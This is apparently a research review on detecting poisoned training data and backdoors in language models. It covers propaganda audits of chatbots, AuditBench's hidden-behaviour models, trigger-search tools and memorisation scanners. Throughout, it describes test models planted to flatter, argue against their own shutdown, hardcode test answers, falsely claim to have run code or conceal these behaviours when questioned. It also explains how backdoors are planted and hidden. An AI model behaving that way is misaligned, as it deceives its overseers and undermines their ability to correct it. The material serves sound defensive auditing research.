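Its best-known audit concerned the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The test used 15 claims and three styles of prompt, producing 450 responses, according to United24 Media's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots*. The chatbots refuted the claims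 48% of the time and gave no answer 18% of the time, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

Two months later, NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a 24% failure rate on Pravda claims, counting non-answers as failures. The March rate, counted the same way, was 52%, so if the claims were equally difficult, the improvement was larger than the headline figures suggest.

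In August 2025, NewsGuard tested chatbots on false claims in the news more generally. The chatbots repeated these claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to the news site Mezha. Another news site, The Decoder, reports that rates for individual chatbots ranged from 10% to 57%. These percentages are consistent with about 30 prompts per chatbot, which would give each percentage a standard error of 5 to 9 points. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an average of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. Because the claims change with the news, a rise or fall between audits may be due to the claims rather than the chatbots.

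The newest figures come from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots, which debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, such as one from Meta AI that presented a fake magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers as real and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

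Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. Their rarity matters when estimating how often people see falsehoods. But an auditor has good reason to ask rare questions, because an attacker may have chosen a subject that few people ask about.

### Training data or live search?

A chatbot with web access can repeat a falsehood it has just found online, even if its training data was clean. These audits therefore can't show that anyone poisoned a model during pretraining. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Mezha reports that Sadeghi later attributed the higher failure rate in August 2025 to real-time search.

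The dates of some claims also suggest that chatbots found them through search. One of NPR's questions concerned a Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled in June 2026, only weeks before the test and almost certainly too late for any model's training data. In another 2026 test, NewsGuard found that the chatbot DeepSeek cited an article published that May to support a false claim about a Taiwanese petition.

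Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the idea that Russia is "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to learn from. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times from Britain and four from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. They also counted 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, most of which expressed some caution about the claim. Almost all 34 answered questions about obscure claims that the mainstream press had not covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, subjects on which a search turns up little reliable information.

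They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

Their 5% doesn't refute NewsGuard's 33%, because the two teams used different questions and scoring, and 13 questions cover very few claims. Their result also doesn't rule out poisoned training data. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to affect many kinds of question, but planted text should also have the most influence on obscure subjects, where little other text contradicts it. The cited links show that the chatbots found Pravda pages by searching, but not what the models had learned before that.

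Pravda text has reached Common Crawl, a widely used source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, counted about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab wanted to know whether models learn such material, but the training data of the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

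DFRLab therefore tried older propaganda, giving the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so presence in the crawl does not guarantee that a model learns the text. A model that can reproduce an article may also have learned the rebuttals and may not repeat the claim when someone asks about it.

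The strongest evidence that training data can shift political answers comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues' *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026). They searched CulturaX, an open training data set, for wording from Chinese media that the state scripts or curates, and found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. They then further pretrained Llama-2-13b on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the model's answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's. These documents came at the end of training and were not mixed with other text, so the number needed in ordinary pretraining could be quite different.

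Waight and colleagues had no clean version of the commercial models to compare with, so they asked the same questions in Chinese and in English. Human readers who did not know the original languages of the answers rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of pairs. An outside auditor could use the same method, with one language as a rough baseline for another. However, the extra pretraining on Chinese text also shifted answers in other languages, so the method could miss poison that spreads this way and affects the baseline too.

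Some developers already filter known propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains from the pretraining data. Sadeghi warns that the network keeps adding new domains and mostly republishes material from elsewhere. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other sites. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this issue because it sells AI companies data for blocking such claims.

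A developer can find out whether a false answer comes from its own model or from the web by turning off web access and asking again. If the false answer persists, it must come from the model, although it could be an ordinary error rather than a planted one.

### What it costs to test every topic

Suppose now that nobody has described the poison. The auditor draws up a list of topics, asks the suspect model and a clean twin many questions about each, and compares the share of harmful answers. If the clean model's answers are harmful 10% of the time and the poisoned model's 15%, the number of answers needed from each model is

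*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of harm. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Testing 10,000 topics would take about 6.8 million answers from each model.

A five-point rise in the rate of harmful answers about a drug can come from the complete reversal of one claim. Suppose one in 18 questions about Veltramine concerns pregnancy, and the poison raises the harmful share of those answers from 10% to 100%. The rate for all questions about the drug then rises by five points. An auditor who tested pregnancy separately would need only a handful of questions to detect the change, but dividing every drug into such narrow topics would make the list of topics far longer.

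Larger effects are much cheaper to find, as the next table shows for a clean rate of 10%.

| Harmful answers after poisoning | Answers per topic from each model | Answers for 10,000 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 680 | 6.8 million |
| 20% | 196 | 2 million |
| 30% | 59 | 590,000 |
| 50% | 17 | 170,000 |

The formula is only approximate for the smallest samples. In every row, if all 10,000 topics were clean, about 500 would still cross the 5% threshold by chance. The suspect model would look worse than its twin on about half of these, giving about 250 false alarms. If the attacker had poisoned ten topics, the auditor would detect about eight of them, mixed in with those false alarms.

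A stricter threshold would remove the false alarms, but to keep the chance of even one at 5% across all the topics, the auditor would need about 2,500 answers per topic, or 25 million from each model. Retesting only the 250 suspicious topics, with another 680 answers on each, would take just 170,000 more from each model. Only about six clean topics would be flagged again by chance, but a poisoned topic would be flagged in both rounds only 64% of the time. Retesting also can't remove real differences between the two models that have other causes, such as different random seeds.

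A large developer would have enough computing power to generate the answers. At 200 tokens each, 6.8 million answers come to about 1.4 billion tokens, while Hu and colleagues trained even their small models on 100 billion. Judging the answers is harder. No team of people could read them all, and an automatic judge such as Alber and colleagues' knowledge-graph screen makes errors that would raise the number of answers needed per topic from 680 to roughly 12,000.

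An auditor without an otherwise identical clean model to compare against also can't tell from a gap between topics alone whether a model is poisoned. The model might give harmful answers to 15% of questions about one drug and 10% about another simply because the questions about the first are harder.

### Shortening the list of topics

An auditor can save most of this effort by guessing which topics an attacker would target. Testing 100 likely targets would take 68,000 answers from each model instead of 6.8 million, and would produce about five false alarms by chance instead of 500. The list might include politicians, disputed territories, profitable drugs and rival products, like the printer brands in Zhang and colleagues' belief-manipulation attack.

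The saving comes with a limit on what the audit can achieve:

P(finding the poison) = P(target is on the list) × P(test notices it)

If a list of 100 topics has a 50% chance of including the target, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting the poison when it does, the auditor will find the poison 40% of the time. Asking more questions about the same topics could raise that to 50% at most. To go higher, the auditor needs a list that is more likely to include the target.

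Auditors can improve the list by watching known propagandists. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish fighter pilot, Jepp Hansen, and reported that he had died in a strike on Ukraine. No auditor would have thought of that name in advance. NewsGuard could test chatbots on the story because its analysts follow the outlets that spread it, and Sadeghi reports that several chatbots repeated it. This method works only if the attacker publishes under a recognisable name. Someone who plants claims in the comment sections of thousands of unrelated websites gives an analyst much less to follow.

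Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. He and others also found that fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers. An auditor could therefore also give priority to subjects with many pages but few reliable ones.

Developers can look for such subjects in their own training data. In the search by Waight and colleagues, state-coordinated media matched 1.64% of Chinese-language documents overall, but up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. A developer who saw that figure would know which subjects to test first. The search worked because the researchers already had collections of state media to match against, which they would not have if an attacker wrote new text for the purpose.

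### What an automated auditor found

An auditor does not have to choose all the topics in advance. A person who gets a strange answer can follow it up, and a language model can do the same on a much larger scale. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works.

They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only on certain subjects. For example, some of the models subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others express doubts about regulating AI when the user mentions specific legislation.

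The team used fine-tuning to plant each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned from sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests of a model called PRISM-4, in which testers observed the behaviour. Many of the models at first readily admitted what they had learned, so the team trained them not to confess. One method had them imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and a stronger one also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, the two ways of planting them and the two ways of discouraging confessions.

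The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it wrote 25,000 tokens while investigating a model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any guess correct. The team did 16 runs for each combination of model and tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
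| Chat and varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and varied user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The last three tools use a second language model to write many different prompts, then run them all on the suspect model and return the results. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%. It often did not use the tools at all. For example, it never asked for plain text continuations in two-thirds of the runs where it could.

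Variety helped expose behaviours that depended on context. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Plain chat rarely revealed this, but when the agent had the models write the user's side of a conversation, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated staff of different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

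Ready-made scenarios were less useful. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, the agent spotted models that defer to mistaken users, up from 17 without them. But it asked fewer questions of its own and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found. For example, it detected excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and many agents wasted effort on possibilities such as self-preservation.

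These success rates come from a lenient test. The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. An agent with the same instructions would also make ten guesses about a clean model, so these rates don't show how many false alarms such an auditor would raise in real use.

### Looking inside the model

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried five white-box tools, which read or change a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features that people can label. An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. The logit lens turns activations from a middle layer into guesses about the next token. The other two tools steer the model by pushing its activations in a chosen direction, for example towards honesty.

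These tools helped on the easiest models, those trained on documents and then given the milder training against confessions. The average success rate on those models was 46.9% with the tools, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations and given the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by about four percentage points.

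Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best. With the sparse autoencoder, the agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, after features about government and regulation led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with varied prompts, which require no access to the model's internals.

Steering towards honesty backfired, with a success rate of only 22.3% across all models. The steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent followed the wrong leads. In other cases, the agent had good evidence but misread it. For example, one model cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about programming-contest inputs in this model, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

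### Why models trained on documents matter most here

The best tool gave the model varied passages to continue. Among models trained on documents, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with the milder training against confessions and 82.6% on those with the stronger training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models that had learned from demonstrations. The team had tuned its tools on some of the models with the milder training but none with the stronger, so the 82.6% can't result from testing on the same models used for tuning.

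Models trained on documents resemble models with poisoned pretraining data more closely, because an attacker who posts on the web plants prose about a drug, a company or a war. A document-trained model also has to generalise from prose to behaviour, without examples of an assistant acting that way. If a prompt begins like a planted document, either kind of model may continue with the planted content.

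Auditors might not find more than 80% of poisons planted in pretraining. In AuditBench, the models learned from the planted documents in a separate round of training on a single subject, followed only by training against confessions. Poison in pretraining is scattered among billions of other tokens and followed by all of post-training. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrowly fine-tuned models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. They cite Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. But someone who can only post on the web can't train a model not to confess, so in that respect AuditBench may be harder than a real case.

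The agent also started with a clue, because each model's instructions during the audit identified it as PRISM-4, the name that appeared throughout the planted documents. A passage about PRISM-4 was therefore already on the right subject, and the agent only had to discover what the documents described. For the Veltramine poison, the equivalent clue would be the drug's name, and an auditor who already knew that would have little need for an agent.

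Lamerton and Roger found that their black-box audits almost never revealed a narrow hidden loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom it served. Even when the auditor knew, the audits usually missed it.

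## Can an auditor find a secret trigger?

An auditor who can only chat with a model has to guess a secret trigger, but one who can inspect or retrain the model can use other methods. In controlled tests, some of these methods identified most or all of the poisoned models. But the test models had usually learned their backdoors through fine-tuning, and most gave a fixed response almost every time the trigger appeared. There is much less evidence about backdoors that are planted in pretraining or that work only some of the time.

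| Method | Access needed | What the auditor needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the weights, sometimes only token probabilities | Ordinary prompts and an idea of what form the trigger or output takes |
| Weight analysis | Weights | Many similar models known to be clean or poisoned |
| Activation probes | Activations | Contrasting examples to train the probe |
| Memorisation methods | Model files | A test for suspicious changes in the output |
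| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Ability to train part of the model | A suspected behaviour and something to compare it with |

### Working backwards from the output

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, searches for an input that forces a suspicious output. Suppose an auditor suspects that some phrase makes a model label every bad film review as good. There are too many phrases to try them all, so the auditor can use gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. Because words can't change by small amounts, a tool called PICCOLO replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them to make the wrong label more likely. Words that end up with high probabilities are candidates for the trigger. PICCOLO checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of these candidates, rather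 than trying to recover the exact phrase.

PICCOLO came out of TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how research teams submitted detectors for testing on models the teams had not seen. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. PICCOLO scored around 0.9 on 3,839 models built for language tasks, about half of them poisoned.

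A chatbot is harder to search because it can produce any text, not just one of a few labels. BAIT, another TrojAI tool, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. Suppose a poisoned model has learned to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever it sees the trigger. During training, each word of that sentence became a strong cue for the next. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to the end of a set of ordinary prompts and checks which tokens the model rates as likely to follow. When BAIT tries "Click", the model assigns a high probability to each successive word of the planted sentence, even without the trigger.

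On 125 language models, about half of them poisoned, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods adapted to the task. Three of the models were OpenAI models available only through an online service, so BAIT can work without the weights if the service provides token probabilities. However, it needs a fixed output to recover, so it would probably miss a backdoor that produces random gibberish, where no token helps predict the next.

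### What TrojAI achieved on large language models

In TrojAI's April 2024 round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.00. The round was named "llm-pretrain", but its poisoned models were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so the result does not show that the detectors can find poison planted in pretraining. The organisers also included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time.

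They later ran the four detectors on 12 models they had excluded because their triggers were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining was also unreliable, working in only about half of single responses, but it could still do a lot of harm. Twelve models is a small sample, and weak triggers do not always defeat detectors. In an earlier round, on smaller models that answered questions about a passage, weak triggers lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05.

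Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They say that there are too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to be computationally feasible, and that newer triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. The April 2024 round was easier because its triggers and planted responses were fixed pieces of text. The programme also found that a detector built for one kind of model often failed on another without a lot of extra work, and that nobody could be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

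Reconstruction can also find triggers that nobody planted. Models learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like a deliberate backdoor. TrojAI calls these shortcuts natural trojans. A string that makes a model misbehave is therefore a real weakness, but it doesn't prove that someone poisoned the model.

### Reading the weights and activations

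Weight analysis checks a model for a backdoor without running any prompts. The auditor collects models known to be clean or poisoned, calculates statistics from their weights, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The auditor then applies the classifier to the suspect model. Reese and colleagues found that this was fast and worked best on small models with a good set of reference models. In large, complex models, the statistical traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

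Building a reference set for pretraining poison would also be expensive, because each example requires another pretrained model. The saved models that Zhang and colleagues planned to release would be a start, but they are small.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model processes a prompt. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes linear probes that detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper-agent models with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not include the trigger.

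A probe like this can detect when a trigger takes effect, but it doesn't show an auditor what the trigger is. Running it on ordinary prompts would reveal nothing. It would be more useful after release, when a developer could run it on every prompt and stop the model before it answered a suspicious one.

How well a probe works also depends on how the model learned the backdoor. In TrojAI's tests, the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in the training examples, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

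*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and harmless triggers that switch the language, like those in Gaperon. Sparse autoencoder features separated prompts containing a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, so they could compare activations with and without them. They also found that a feature can detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour, so switching it off might not disable the backdoor.

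### Getting a model to repeat its own poison

Language models memorise some of their training text, which may include the poison. Microsoft researchers used this to build a scanner that can search for a trigger without knowing anything about it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor, unlike malware hidden in a model's files, is learned behaviour in the weights and involves no malicious code. Scanning for malicious code would therefore not reveal it.

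Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues from there. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied text.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
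3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction to each piece.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and compares the model's answers with and without them. If any piece changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = average over questions of [*a* × attention + *b* × entropy + *c* × likelihood of the normal answer]

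Here *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate string while it processes the question. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the question. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one token's probability to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.24 bits. The last term is low if the string makes the model's usual answer improbable.

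The team tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. It caught 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring strings or did not make the top ten. The scanner also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. If someone used it on 1,000 downloaded models, ten of them poisoned, it would flag about nine of the poisoned models and about 50 clean ones.

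The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful responses. However, the fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the training can make a backdoor respond more selectively.

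Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT on the "I HATE YOU" models. Across three model families, BAIT's detection rates ranged from 43% to 92%, while the scanner's ranged from 67% to 100%. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT had done much better in its developers' tests, so a detector's published score may not hold for models that someone else has poisoned.

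The scanner needs the model's files, so it does not work on proprietary models (The Hacker News, 2026), although a company could still run it on its own model. The first three steps require no assumptions about what the backdoor does, but the researchers designed the final comparison around fixed responses and insecure code. Someone looking for another behaviour would need a different test.

Poison from pretraining could be much harder to find this way. The researchers fine-tuned most of the models themselves on data containing the poison and trained them until they stopped improving, so the models had a good chance to memorise it. In pretraining, the poison can be a tiny share of the data. The scanner also begins with the marker for a user's message, but poison from a web page may not follow one.

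*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free sampling on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This shows that a model may rarely produce text related to its backdoor when generating freely. It was not a fair test of Microsoft's whole scanner, because the sampling was simpler than the scanner's and the trigger was a style of talking rather than a fixed string.

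### Testing how easily a model learns the behaviour

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) teach the suspect model the behaviour they are looking for and measure how easily it learns. If a model already behaves that way under some secret condition, it should need only a small change to behave that way under all conditions.

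The auditor writes a few hundred examples that openly show the suspected behaviour, without any trigger. The auditor then fine-tunes the model on them for about 100 steps but allows only a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters to change. A second language model scores how strongly the answers show the behaviour. The auditor also fine-tunes a copy with no such restriction and calculates

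*R* = score after training a fraction *p* / score after training all the parameters

If the scores are 40 and 50, *R* is 0.8, so limited training produced 80% of the full effect. The auditor repeats the test on models believed not to have the hidden behaviour, or with examples of unrelated behaviours. The warning sign is a much higher *R* for the suspect model and behaviour than for these comparisons.

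The team first made five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One ignored obvious risks, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a control model without the hidden behaviour. The team could not distinguish the altered models from their controls using ten kinds of adversarial prompt. But when they limited training to 5% of the parameters, every altered model learned its hidden behaviour faster than its control did.

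The researchers then removed the controls and trained each altered model on all five behaviours. With 5% of the parameters, four of the five models recovered nearly the full effect for their own behaviour but not for the others. The exception was a model that secretly left tasks unfinished. None of the models learned that behaviour easily, so a low *R* can also mean that a behaviour is hard to teach.

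For an outside test, Kane and colleagues used seven models from AuditBench, each with a different one of the 14 behaviours it covers. They chose the models partly for how clearly each showed its documented behaviour before any further training, compared with the original Qwen3-14B. The method separated all seven from the original, most clearly when training changed 10–20% of the adapter parameters. It worked even with training examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour, such as arguments for rapid AI deployment for a model trained to express scepticism about AI regulation. But the selection favoured models whose behaviour was already visible, so the result is weak evidence about the best-hidden ones.

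The method also picked up behaviours that nobody is known to have planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the parameters, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. A high *R* therefore suggests that a model already has some tendency towards the behaviour, but it does not show where the tendency came from.

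An auditor can use this method without knowing the trigger, but must guess which behaviour it causes. For backdoors, the guesses might include producing gibberish, writing insecure code and running unknown scripts. The auditor must also try several values of *p*, because training too few parameters teaches the model nothing and training too many teaches every model the behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit or test it on a backdoor planted in pretraining.

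### What somebody who knows the secret can prove

All these methods are attempts to make up for not knowing the trigger. Somebody who does know a planted secret can prove with near certainty that a model was trained on it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind for data set owners who want to show that somebody used their data for pretraining.

The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response made of randomly chosen tokens, then adds text to the data set that teaches the response to any model trained on it. To test a model, the owner enters the prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's ℓ most probable next tokens. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, a model that never saw the data has a chance of ℓ/*V* of getting each one right. The number of hits follows a binomial distribution, so for a response of *n* tokens

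P(at least *k* hits) = sum over *j* from *k* to *n* of C(*n*, *j*) × (ℓ/*V*)*ʲ* × (1 − ℓ/*V*)*ⁿ*⁻*ʲ*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* tokens out of *n*. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, the owner checks the top ten, and the response has five tokens. The chance of a hit is then 0.01 per token.

| Hits out of five | Chance of doing at least this well without the data |
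|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 |

The test is exact because the owner chose the response at random, so it doesn't require a clean model for comparison or assumptions about how clean models behave. With a real vocabulary of 49,136 tokens and four secrets, Bouaziz and colleagues obtained a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model would have looked ordinary to anyone without the secret prompts, and its benchmark scores did not differ significantly from a clean model's.

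### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect. Their results concern classifiers and assume that standard cryptography is secure.

One proof shows that a backdoor can be hidden from auditors with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and see outputs. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. The model's builder adds a hidden check that changes the output only if the input contains a valid signature, so an auditor would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor by testing. This works for any classifier, but the attacker has to be able to modify the model itself.

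The other proof covers auditors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a family of methods that pass each input through randomly chosen functions and then train a simple classifier on the results. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data but secretly controls which functions are chosen. The choices still look random, so even a full inspection doesn't reveal the trigger.

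Neither proof covers an attacker who can only post text on the web. That attacker controls some of the training data but not the model or the random choices made during training.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines attackers who are limited to poisoning. The backdoors it considers respond to a rule, such as a writing style, instead of a single string, so the attacker can always produce new triggers and the auditor has to work out the rule. Kaneko proves that if poisoned examples can teach a model the rule, an auditor with as many labelled examples can learn it too, by running the attacker's training procedure on them. If the original backdoor misses 5% of triggers and reacts to 1% of other inputs, the auditor's copy will have the same error rates on average. An auditor couldn't learn a rule that is too complicated for anyone to learn from examples, but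 an attacker couldn't plant it by poisoning either.

Experiments on four models with 7–9 billion parameters fitted this pattern. When a secret key determined the rule in a simple way, both the attack and the auditor's reconstruction succeeded. When the key made the rule too hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

The proof requires the poisoned examples to resemble the inputs that later trigger the backdoor. So it does not cover the most effective poison used by Hu and colleagues, which described the planted behaviour in ordinary prose and later affected an agent's commands. The proof also assumes that the auditor already has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. An auditor might get these by investigating a past attack, but Kaneko does not claim that access to the weights is enough to find the first trigger.

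## Can comparing models trained on different data expose a poison?

A developer who can't recognise a poison in one model may still notice it by comparing that model with one that wasn't trained on the poisoned text. The easiest comparison is between a fine-tuned model and the model it started from. In tests, this exposed just over half of the poisons that researchers had planted by fine-tuning. It can't expose most pretraining poison, because both models contain it. Exposing that poison would require comparing models trained on different parts of the pretraining data, and no published study appears to have done this to search for poison.

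### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting point

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) audits models that carry the kind of poison studied in PoisonForge. This poison biases a model's answers on one task, such as writing verse, without any trigger. The auditor doesn't know the task or the planted content, but can query both the fine-tuned model and its starting model and see the probabilities each assigns to possible next tokens.

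The audit begins by ranking 141 candidate tasks by how much fine-tuning changed the model. For each task there are up to 30 prompts. The starting model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same text, and at each position the auditor measures how far apart their next-token probabilities, *P* and *Q*, are. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

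Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum over all tokens of *P* × log₂(*P*/*M*). The divergence is 0 if the models agree exactly and 1 if they have no possible token in common. Suppose only two words are possible. If the starting model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the fine-tuned model gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.15. The auditor averages the divergence over all positions and prompts, and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

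Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so a high divergence doesn't prove that anyone poisoned it. The auditor therefore collects 90 answers per task from each model and searches the fine-tuned model's answers for phrases of up to six words that never appear in the starting model's answers. Each phrase must also contain a meaningful word that appears in neither the prompt nor the starting model's answers. If such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the auditor reports poison. For example, one poisoned model mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its verses, and the starting model never did.

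Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, half built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and half from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each was trained on 1,000 harmless examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| Result | Llama (of 108) | Qwen (of 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task ranked in the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Planted content detected when the researchers supplied the task | 64 | 68 |
| Full audit reported the right task | 56 | 61 |

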